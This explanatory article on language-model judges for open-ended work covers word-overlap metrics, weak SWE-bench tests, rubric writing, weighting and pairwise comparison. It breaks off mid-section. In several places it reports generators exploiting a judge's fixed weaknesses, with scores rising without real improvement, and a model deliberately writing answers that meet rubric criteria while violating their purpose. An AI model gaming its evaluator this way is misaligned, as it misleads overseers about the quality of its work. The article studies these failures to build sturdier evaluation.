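# Automated judges in feedback loops for open-ended work such as writing and debugging

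## Why open-ended work needs a judge

An automated judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that evaluates a piece of work, usually one produced by another model. Developers use judges when no ordinary program can do the checking. A program can confirm a sum or the legality of a chess move, but it can't evaluate an essay or a building design, and it can only partly check most software repairs. Many different results would be acceptable in these open-ended tasks, so a program has no single answer to look for. A system can still improve at such work through trial and feedback if something supplies the feedback. People did this first, but language models now do much of it because people are slow and expensive.

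### An essay and a bug

One example of open-ended work is revising a 600-word student essay to tighten its argument that a town should close its main street to cars. If a teacher has already written a good revision, it can serve as a reference, a known good answer for comparison. The simplest way to score an automatic revision is to measure how much of its wording matches the teacher's. BLEU (2002) measures what share of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE (2004) focuses more on how much of the reference appears in the output. Its common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. It divides that length by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into one score between 0 and 1.

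Suppose one of the teacher's sentences is "The council should close the street to cars." Measured against that sentence, "The council should not close the street to cars" in a revision gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.94, while "Traffic has no place on this road" gets 0.

Revision brings a further problem, because a good revision keeps most of the original. If the teacher replaced 60 of the 600 words, a program that returns the essay unchanged scores about 0.9. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), whose *HyperEdit* method trains models to edit text, point out that unchanged words can produce high scores on the standard metrics even when a model makes none of the right edits. They count only the edited passages, which removes the credit for copying, but the edits still have to match one editor's wording. In *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023), copying the original sentence earned high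 BLEU scores, and cutting the last 20% of its words earned high scores on SARI, a metric designed for simplification.

*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, rates BLEU a good metric for machine translation, the task it was designed for. BLEU presumably works there because the source sentence determines most of what the output should contain. Outside translation, it tracks human opinion poorly. For chatbots, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a correlation with human ratings of −0.88 for one version of BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE-L, so higher scores went with conversation that people liked less. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), a program that copied an existing answer to a similar question outscored two published systems.

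The bug comes from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. A user reported that its diagram-drawing component ignored type hints, the notes programmers use to declare that a value is text, a number and so on. The user gave one small example and its desired output. This leaves much unspecified, such as what to show for a hint that allows several types.

Software allows a better check than word overlap because anyone can run the code. Maintainers who fix a bug usually add tests, small programs that fail on the old code and pass on the new. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real tasks from open-source projects, grades a model's patch (its proposed change to the code) by running tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a pylint bug whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears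 nowhere in the user's report, so many correct fixes fail before any test of their behaviour runs. OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found that 35.5% had tests enforcing details that a correct fix did not need, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour missing from the task description. OpenAI picked those 138 because one of its models kept failing them, so the rates across all 500 are probably lower.

Tests can also pass wrong fixes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes one for the plotting package seaborn, which mishandled missing values when fitting curves. The wrong fix passed because the test tried only the case where both inputs had missing values. To measure how often this happens, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed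 the original tests. About one in five (2,184) now failed. In one task from the web framework Django, 25 patches broke on any password that was not stored as text, but they had passed because the original test tried only text. Part of the stronger test suite depends on model judgment. Yu and colleagues generated deliberately faulty patches and had three language models vote on whether each one still did the same thing as the accepted fix.

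A patch can also behave correctly and still be bad work. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that tests miss, including needless complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, project maintainers read patches that had passed the tests and would have rejected roughly half. A sensible loop still runs the tests, because they are easy to run and the failures they catch are mostly real. But they check only what someone thought to test, so they leave other aspects of a patch's quality unassessed.

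### The loop and its parts

The model that writes the revision or the patch is the generator (papers on training often call it the policy). The judge evaluates the result and gives a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two pieces. It can also give a critique, which explains the verdict in writing. For the street essay, the verdict might be 6 out of 10, and the critique might be that the second paragraph asserts a gain for local shops without evidence. In a feedback loop, the generator produces work and the judge evaluates it. Then the generator revises the work, the system keeps the best attempt, or training adjusts the generator. BLEU can supply a score for such a loop but can't explain it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) name explanation and scale as the two main benefits of a model judge.

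A judge in a feedback loop has to reduce its assessment to a simple output. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model judges, sorts the possible outputs into scores, rankings and selections. But an essay has an argument, evidence, a tone and a voice, and one of these can improve while another gets worse, so somebody has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

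Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write the usual arrangement as a sum:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Each g is 1 if the work meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. The piece with the higher total wins. Suppose draft A of the street essay is clear and keeps the student's voice but misstates an accident figure, while draft B has every fact right but is unclear and loses the student's voice. With equal weights, A wins by 2 to 1. If accuracy counts triple, B wins by 3 to 2, even though neither draft has changed.

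Even without explicit weights, a judge that only has to pick the better draft trades accuracy against clarity, but nobody can see at what rate. Overlapping criteria can also change that rate by accident. "Clear", "easy to follow" and "well organised" will mostly rise and fall together, so a list with all three counts clarity three times. Shen and colleagues reduce the weights of criteria that move together for this reason. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a single total gives little idea of why a piece failed, and so little to work with in the next attempt. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights, at least makes the trade-off visible, so people can argue about it.

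### What human judgment costs

A person could make these decisions, but reading all the answers would be slow even for a modest training run. Suppose a developer trains a generator for 300 steps. At each step, the generator answers 32 prompts eight times each, a person judges every answer, and training shifts the generator slightly towards the answers that did well. This run yields 300 × 32 × 8 = 76,800 answers. At three minutes per answer, reading them takes 3,840 hours, or two years for one person working 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year.

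Hiring more readers only partly solves the problem, because they can't start on a step's 256 answers until the previous step has updated the generator that writes them. With 32 readers taking eight answers each, a step takes 24 minutes of reading. The full run takes three working weeks of continuous reading, during which the hardware is mostly idle, and developers normally want several runs to compare settings.

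Real collections of human verdicts are small by this measure. Zheng and colleagues, who call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", gathered about 3,000 votes from experts. Their public website, where visitors chose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, drew about 30,000 votes in its first month. At that rate, collecting enough verdicts for the modest run would take two and a half months. Many patches also take far longer than three minutes to judge. In OpenAI's audit of 138 coding tasks, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

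Training runs have become longer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on short fiction and found it still improving after 1,000 steps. At the batch sizes above, 1,000 steps would produce 256,000 answers, which would take a person 12,800 hours to read. Their method also compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, so a prompt with eight answers requires 28 comparisons for each criterion.

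### Whether judging is easier than producing

Using a model as the judge makes sense only if it can judge better than it can write. Otherwise its verdicts would add nothing to its drafts. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that several current methods, including generating many attempts and keeping the best, are based on the belief that checking is easier than producing.

The premise seems to hold for short fiction. Motwani and colleagues define a model as having a generation–verification gap if the piece it picks from N of its own attempts is better, on average, than a single attempt. They tested two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. The chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time from N = 2 upwards. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the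 larger model. Their explanation is that a writer has to search a vast space of possible stories, while a judge only has to rank the stories it is given.

The scorer in that experiment was another language model, GPT-5.2, so the result shows only that a small model's preferences agree with a bigger model's. Human readers provide better evidence. After the 4-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself, people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The model could evidently recognise better stories than it could yet write.

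On open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. A judge that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were, so this result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

Checking work is not always faster than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on which tasks AI will master first, Wei observes that checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. A generator can write in a second that accidents on the main street fell by a third after a trial closure, but a judge needs the town's accident records to check the claim. For some programming tasks, Wei says, following another person's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing it oneself.

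A more general reason to doubt the advantage of judging over producing comes from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which argues that when a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by working out their own and comparing. As the number of right answers grows, producing one gets easier because any of them will do, but the judge has to tell barely acceptable answers from barely unacceptable ones. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable results by definition, so the advantage of judging should be smallest there.

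A judge can be fallible and still do better than a fixed answer key, partly because a loop can often avoid borderline cases. A judge that chooses the better of two drafts never has to decide whether either is good enough. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* adds that deciding whether a given solution is acceptable is much easier than listing every acceptable solution in advance, and such a list is roughly what a reference answer or a test suite would need to be.

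There is also evidence against the premise that judging is easier than producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* itself discusses an earlier finding that models are better at writing the expected result for a software test than at telling which of several supplied results are correct. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved a wrong answer to an elementary maths problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answer it was shown had misled it. The premise seems safest for comparing short pieces whose merits are all visible in the text, and weakest where the verdict depends on facts elsewhere, in the world or in the rest of the codebase. Wei notes that an answer key, or a test suite with ample coverage, makes a slow check quick, and giving a judge the accident records along with the essay should help in the same way.

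### From word counts to model judges

BLEU and ROUGE, which count exact word matches, dominated automatic scoring of text for most of two decades. Around 2020 researchers began to replace them with metrics such as BERTScore, which use small language models to compare texts and can count "road" and "street" as close in meaning. Li and colleagues note that these newer metrics still measured qualities such as helpfulness poorly.

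Developers also built reward models by collecting human choices between pairs of answers and training a model to predict them. The prediction, a single number, then served as the target for training a chatbot. This brought human preferences into the loop without needing a person at every step, but nobody could tell from the number what people had liked about an answer. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model to give the feedback, guided by written principles. Chen and colleagues count it among the efforts that made unspoken standards explicit.

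Model judges became common after Zheng and colleagues published their study in 2023. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 demanding questions with follow-ups in eight categories, including writing, and had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. The paper also documented faults, such as a tendency to favor whichever answer came first, but the high agreement was enough for many developers to stop waiting for human votes.

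In 2023, automated judges mostly compared finished chatbots. Now their verdicts also guide training, where the generator can learn to exploit any fixed weakness in the judge. When Motwani and colleagues kept the rubric fixed during training, the judge's scores for the model's stories rose almost to the maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model showed no consistent improvement. To address this, they added a new criterion every 100 steps.

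In programming, better generators increase the need for a judge. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. AI agents did much of this work, running the tests, reading the surrounding code and studying failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. Human engineers separately reviewed the same suspect tasks. They found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that accepted incomplete fixes, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

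## Writing the criteria

A judge given the street essay and asked "How good is this?" has to use a standard that nobody can inspect. The first step in building a feedback loop is to write the standard down, because every verdict depends on it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) even treats one model with two different rubrics as two different judges. It describes a shop whose policy allows 30 days for returning electronics. If the rubric only requires replies to be "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day window.

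### One impression or several criteria

Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores qualities such as organisation and evidence separately. An atomic rubric consists of statements so small that the judge only has to answer yes or no. The next section compares this format with ratings.

An overall judgment suits work whose parts depend on one another. A joke in the street essay may help if the argument around it is sound and hurt if it isn't, which is hard to express as separate criteria. An overall judgment also takes only one call to the model. But separate criteria give the generator something to revise, let people check the judge point by point, and make it harder for elegant prose to raise the mark for evidence.

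Splitting quality into criteria does not necessarily bring a judge's scores closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared model and human scores on school essays in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the essays identically and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On argumentative essays, GPT-4o reached 0.44 for overall quality and between 0.36 and 0.50 for five separate criteria. Adding background information and three scored examples raised the range for the separate criteria to 0.47–0.55. The same additions did not help Llama 3.1 70B, whose agreement with human scores stayed level or fell slightly on every criterion.

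The policy research organisation RAND ran a broader comparison. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five grading methods:

- The single-rubric method puts the whole rubric, with a description of each score, into one call and gets one score back.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method checks each required item in a separate call and adds up the yeses.
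- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. An optimiser then sets their weights using 85 synthetic graded samples.
- DSPy, a software package, searches for prompt wording that lowers the error on synthetic samples.

Experts had already scored all the work, which consisted of 235 argumentative essays by school students, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (the HarmBench set), 48 long biology answers, and logs of AI agents attempting six DNA-ordering tasks. Five models served as judges: Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The table shows the average distance between a judge's score and the experts' score across all five judges, as a percentage of the scale.

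| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12.9 | 13.5 | – | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| HarmBench | 11.9 | 45.4 | – | 25.7 | 20.5 |
| Biology answers | 16.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | – | 21.5 |
| DNA-ordering logs | 5.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | – | 19.0 |

On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, an error of 12.9% is about 0.6 of a point. The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 judge-benchmark pairings and tied in one more. Decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten pairings where RAND tried it. The list of items helped the three cheaper judges on the biology answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did better with the whole list at once, but with only 48 answers, these differences could be due to chance.

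The report's headline figure is that the single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker graders (GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model, Prometheus), not to the other four methods. On the essays, the single rubric's lead over metaprompting is too small to matter.

RAND's result is also compatible with written criteria, because the single rubric contains them. It is evidence against scoring each criterion separately, though the test somewhat favoured the single rubric. The essay experts had used that rubric to give one overall score, so the single-rubric judge was following their procedure. Separate scoring also depended on weights fitted to synthetic samples, which Dev and colleagues suspect did not resemble the real ones. A developer who needs only a grade should probably start with one rubric and one call. If the generator has to revise the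 draft, knowing which criterion failed may be worth some loss of accuracy.

### General or specific, with or without a reference

General criteria such as "clear" and "complete" apply to any essay, so a developer can write them once, but most competent drafts meet them. A criterion written for the street essay, such as "answers the objection that closure would push traffic past the school", distinguishes between drafts better but can't be reused for the next essay. Specific criteria can also cover needs that the request doesn't state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

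Reusable criteria can be too narrow or too broad. One of the six sets that Roy and colleagues examined had 20 criteria that each applied to about 3% of prompts on average. Another had four criteria that applied to 82% of prompts, but they applied even more often to prompts from unrelated collections, so they captured little about the work being judged.

Many developers combine general criteria with criteria written for each request. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to revise their writing, does this with general criteria for fluency, completeness and creativity. *PaperGym* (2026) combines the two for research plans. *RubricAtlas* (2026) instead creates criteria for each type of research report, based on the questions that experts' reports of that type repeatedly address.

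A reference can supply points that the person or model writing the criteria would have missed. *PaperGym* therefore draws some criteria from the research question alone and others from the question plus a reference answer. But one author's incidental choices can then become requirements. If the teacher's revision of the street essay opens with an anecdote, a rubric derived from it may require one. To reduce this risk, *RubricAtlas* uses many expert reports.

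When the judge itself sees the reference, the result depends on which text it breaks into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges decide whether a reference fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. Answers that left out half of the reference's content counted as partly supported. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these when it listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference, because the claims that remained were all correct. It recognised 87% when it listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer. Listing the reference's claims used 28% more tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) than judging the answer as a whole.

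For false answers based on common misconceptions, listing the answer's own claims worked at least as well as an overall judgment. An essay can leave out half of the teacher's points and still be good, so checking against the reference makes sense only for points that every acceptable essay needs. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

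### Weights and penalties

Once the criteria exist, a program can turn the judge's answers into a score:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the draft) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight. It lowers the top of the fraction when the draft has the fault, and it never enters the bottom. Here is a rubric for the street essay with two drafts:

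| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues throughout for closing the street | 3 | yes | yes |
| Answers the shopkeepers' main objection | 2 | yes | no |
| Keeps the student's voice | 2 | no | no |
| Contains an invented figure | −1 | yes | no |

Draft A scores (3 + 2 − 1) ÷ 7 = 4/7, or 0.57. Draft B scores 3/7, or 0.43, so A wins. If the teacher considers invention a more serious fault and sets the penalty at −3, A drops to 2/7, or 0.29, and B wins.

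Dividing by the total of the positive weights puts an essay with four criteria and a report with twenty on the same scale, so that each counts equally in an average. It does not change which draft of the same essay scores highest. The maximum score is 1, but scores can be negative. For example, a draft with an invented figure and no merits scores −1/7. On a medical benchmark, Shen and colleagues average the scores before raising a negative average to zero. Raising each negative score to zero before averaging would erase the difference between a bad draft and a terrible one.

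A penalty should describe the fault, so that "yes" means the fault is present. If the last line of the rubric read "Contains no invented figures" and still had a weight of −1, drafts without invented figures would lose a point. Shen and colleagues note that any penalty can become a positive criterion. With "Contains no invented figures" at +1, A scores 5/8 and B 4/8, the same order as with the original penalty. But a blank page now scores 1/8 because it contains no invented figures. With ten such criteria, a short and empty draft would score fairly well.

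A draft's strengths can also outweigh a penalty. If an invented figure should rule a draft out, the rubric needs a firmer rule, such as a maximum score of 0.4 for any draft that contains one. Roy and colleagues try repairs that include score caps, clauses naming things that deserve no credit, and rules that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. To test the repairs, they had one model try to write answers that scored well on a criterion while violating its purpose. The success rate fell from 46.4% before the repairs to 36.0% after, and agreement among judges barely changed. A second model decided which attempts had succeeded, and human annotators confirmed about 73% of the successes it flagged.

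Judges do not reliably enforce firm rules. Zhang and colleagues describe one that noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose that answer because its explanation was better. If the judge assesses each criterion and a program does the arithmetic and applies the score caps, the judge no longer has the discretion to override a rule.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write good criteria without seeing the work. Scientists wrote the rubrics for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, before reading any AI-generated paper. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that experts later raised as reviewers, and the automated judge agreed with the expert on 80% of them. The rubrics missed some complaints, such as one expert's remark that a paper did not "tell a story". The benchmark therefore uses its rubrics to check necessary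 conditions, and human reviewers judge scientific merit.

Hiring experts to write a rubric for every task is expensive, so developers often have models write the rubrics. *RubricBench* measures how much this reduces judges' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

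| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with their own. More computation didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of the human criteria and 58.0% with its own full rubric. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria.

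Zhang and colleagues favoured hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This is why some judges scored below 50% without a rubric, and the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. But the hard pairs matter because training rewards a generator for polished bad answers when they fool the judge.

Later studies suggest that models write better criteria when they have more material. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines rubrics for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced a research paper's experiments. The existing benchmark, PaperBench, needs a separate expert rubric for each paper. Hong and colleagues had two models write rubrics in four settings, then compared the resulting scores with those from the expert rubrics. Extra support for the models brought the scores much closer, and the best setting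 approached the human baseline. The wording of the criteria became only somewhat closer to the experts', so rather different rubrics can produce similar scores. The model-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, leaned towards high scores and adapted poorly to the paper's field.

Deciding what a criterion should check is also easier than knowing the correct answer. A criterion such as "reports revenue growth" is much weaker than one that also gives the correct figure. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a guided method for generating finance rubrics, matched both the criterion and its expected value for 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark. Competing methods named most of the experts' criteria but left out the values.

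A compromise is to have people set the standard and a model put it into usable form. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts a human rubric into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to support its decisions with evidence, quoted exactly where possible, and adjusts the results to the human scale. In most of the settings tested, which included essay scoring, the resulting scores agreed with human scores better than those from the alternatives.

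### Recursive decomposition

Another approach is to look for criteria in the differences between actual answers. Shen and colleagues call theirs Recursive Rubric Decomposition. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample answers and proposes criteria, about seven on average.
2. The judge checks every criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, it is too coarse, and the model splits it. For the street essay, "gives evidence" might become "cites accident figures for this street" and "says where the figures come from".
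3. A filter discards any criterion that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from a stronger one, GPT-4o. Another filter discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By the third round there are usually about 20 criteria.
5. The program sets the weights so that criteria that rise and fall together count for less.

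The last step follows from a bound that Shen and colleagues derive on the probability of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, all *m* criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. The bound is then

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

where μ measures how strongly a criterion points to the better answer and σ how noisy it is. The final fraction is in effect the number of independent criteria. With no correlation, 20 criteria count as 20. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.9, and no number of additional criteria would bring the total above 2. The program can estimate correlations from the judge's answers alone, so this weighting needs no human labels.

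Shen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o as both rubric writer and judge. JudgeBench is a set of difficult answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and they used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o had written both answers. PPE contains about 10,200 pairs that visitors to Zheng and colleagues' chatbot website had voted on.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
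| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Recursive, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o judged less accurately with criteria written without seeing any answers (second row) than with no criteria, and its accuracy on JudgeBench was below chance. Using sample answers to write the criteria accounts for much of the improvement on JudgeBench, but on PPE, which is closer to ordinary writing, only the recursive versions beat having no rubric.

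The samples have to be good and varied. JudgeBench accuracy was 73.3% when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied them, but fell to 60.3% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini. Repeated splitting can also produce criteria that reflect stylistic quirks of the eight samples. The filter that relies on the stronger model can discard good criteria on tasks where people prefer caution or brevity, so Shen and colleagues recommend switching it off for those tasks.

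These results are compatible with RAND's, in which decomposition always lost, because the methods and tasks differed. RAND's method split an existing rubric into smaller pieces without adding information, and it had to reproduce an overall grade. Recursive decomposition adds criteria that real answers reveal, and it only has to choose the better of two answers. It also produces useful scores for training, which a later section covers.

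### How criteria fail

Some faults in a criterion are visible in its wording. Roy and colleagues check that each criterion measures one thing, does not contradict itself, relies only on evidence the judge can see, describes high and low performance concretely, and has a clear scope. A judge can still rank drafts badly using a rubric that passes all these checks.

Overlapping criteria distort the total score by counting the same quality more than once. If a rubric gives equal weight to "accurate", "clear", "easy to follow" and "well organised", a clear draft with wrong facts scores 0.75, and an accurate but confusing one scores 0.25. If the developer merges the last three criteria into one, both drafts score 0.5. Criteria probably overlap if they nearly always get the same answer as each other on any given draft.

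A missing criterion is harder to find because it doesn't show in the scores, and only a comparison with human verdicts exposes it. In one *RubricBench* case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and the one that asked for the rate failed.

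Rubrics also tend to accumulate criteria that are easy to check. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 17.9% of model-written criteria received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of human ones. A rubric for the street essay might have six one-point criteria, covering things like word count, a title and three cited sources, and a three-point criterion for whether the essay would persuade a resident who drives to work. An unpersuasive draft that meets all six small criteria would score 6/9 (0.67), while a persuasive draft that meets only two of them would score 5/9 (0.56). Experts can make this mistake too. According to *FinAutoRubric*, the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that were not requested in the question.

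Over-specified criteria give full credit to only one of several acceptable solutions. In another *RubricBench* example, the user asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of a different database, MongoDB, which is not realistic. The model-written rubric required a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. Under that rubric, a partial converter presented as complete scored higher than an answer that stated its limits and covered a defined subset. If one of four equally weighted criteria requires a particular library, a perfect solution that uses another library can't score above 0.75. When several drafts that people like all fail the same criterion, the problem is probably the criterion. Rubrics for code are especially prone to over-specification, as the section on debugging explains.

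The leniency that Hong and colleagues found also makes it hard to tell drafts apart. If all eight drafts of an essay score between 0.9 and 1, the average looks excellent, but the scores hardly help in choosing a draft or deciding what to revise. One way to show the differences is to split the criteria that nearly every draft meets, as recursive decomposition does.

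## Asking the judge for a verdict

Once the rubric is written, a developer has to decide what to put in each call to the judge and what form the answer should take. A call about the street essay contains the assignment, one or two drafts, and some or all of the criteria. The developer may ask for a yes or no, a rating, or a choice between drafts, with or without a critique. These decisions affect the verdicts and the cost, and can affect how well a generator learns from the judge.

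### Scoring one draft or comparing two

Scoring takes one call per draft and can apply an absolute standard, such as whether the essay is ready to hand in. But judges reuse the same few scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Choosing the top-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

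GPT-5 did much better when asked which of two answers was better than when asked to score them. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% with scoring to 4% with comparison, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. About 500 of the pairs set a deliberately bad answer against a decent one, which makes the results look better than they would on close calls. But when the scores had tied and one answer was better, GPT-5 picked the better one 78.5% of the time by comparison, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show.

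A comparison can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers almost the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. Forced to pick a winner, the same models often chose differently when asked again. Letting the judge declare a tie, as Landesberg did, should reduce this problem.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as drafts are added. Comparing every pair among N drafts takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because judges tend to favour one position. The table gives the number of calls for eight drafts and a rubric with four criteria.

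| Method | Calls | Eight drafts, four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per draft | N | 8 |
| One score per criterion | 4N | 32 |
| Every pair, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Every pair, both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 |
| Every pair, both orders, each criterion | 4N(N − 1) | 224 |

Comparing also takes longer because the judge must read two drafts each time. When Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers, they used more than twice as many tokens as when scoring and chose worse answers. GPT-4.1 mini captured 12% of the possible improvement by comparing and 26% by scoring, while GPT-5 captured 69% by comparing and 80% by scoring. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they suggest that the result for two answers may not extend to larger sets. Comparison seems most worthwhile when a loop has two candidates, such as a draft and its revision. With more, a developer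 could score them all and compare only the highest-scoring ones.

### Turning wins into a scale

A set of comparisons gives wins and losses, but a loop often needs a score for each draft. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It gives every draft a strength *s* and assumes that the chance of one draft beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

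P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal strengths give each draft a 50% chance. A program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Suppose the judge compares drafts A and B nine times and A wins six. It then compares B and C nine times and B wins six. Winning two-thirds of the time means odds of 2 to 1, which corresponds to a gap in strength of ln 2, or 0.69. Only gaps matter, so the program can set C at 0, which puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.39. The model then predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although the judge never compared them. A loop can therefore make fewer calls by comparing only some of the pairs. If A had won all nine comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so programs usually limit the size of the gaps.

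A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three margins are the same, the drafts get equal strengths, and the final scores don't show that the judge contradicted itself. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found such circles in the verdicts of eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles. When they combined the eight judges' verdicts by averaging each summary's chances of winning, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with human scores. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same verdicts still raised the correlation to 0.49. Each judge made 240 comparisons for the 16 summaries of each article, whereas scoring the summaries would have taken 16 calls.

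### What the format does to training

Many training loops score one answer at a time. A common call gives the judge a single criterion and asks for a critique followed by a yes or no. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of this call at a time to see whether the verdicts would train a better generator.

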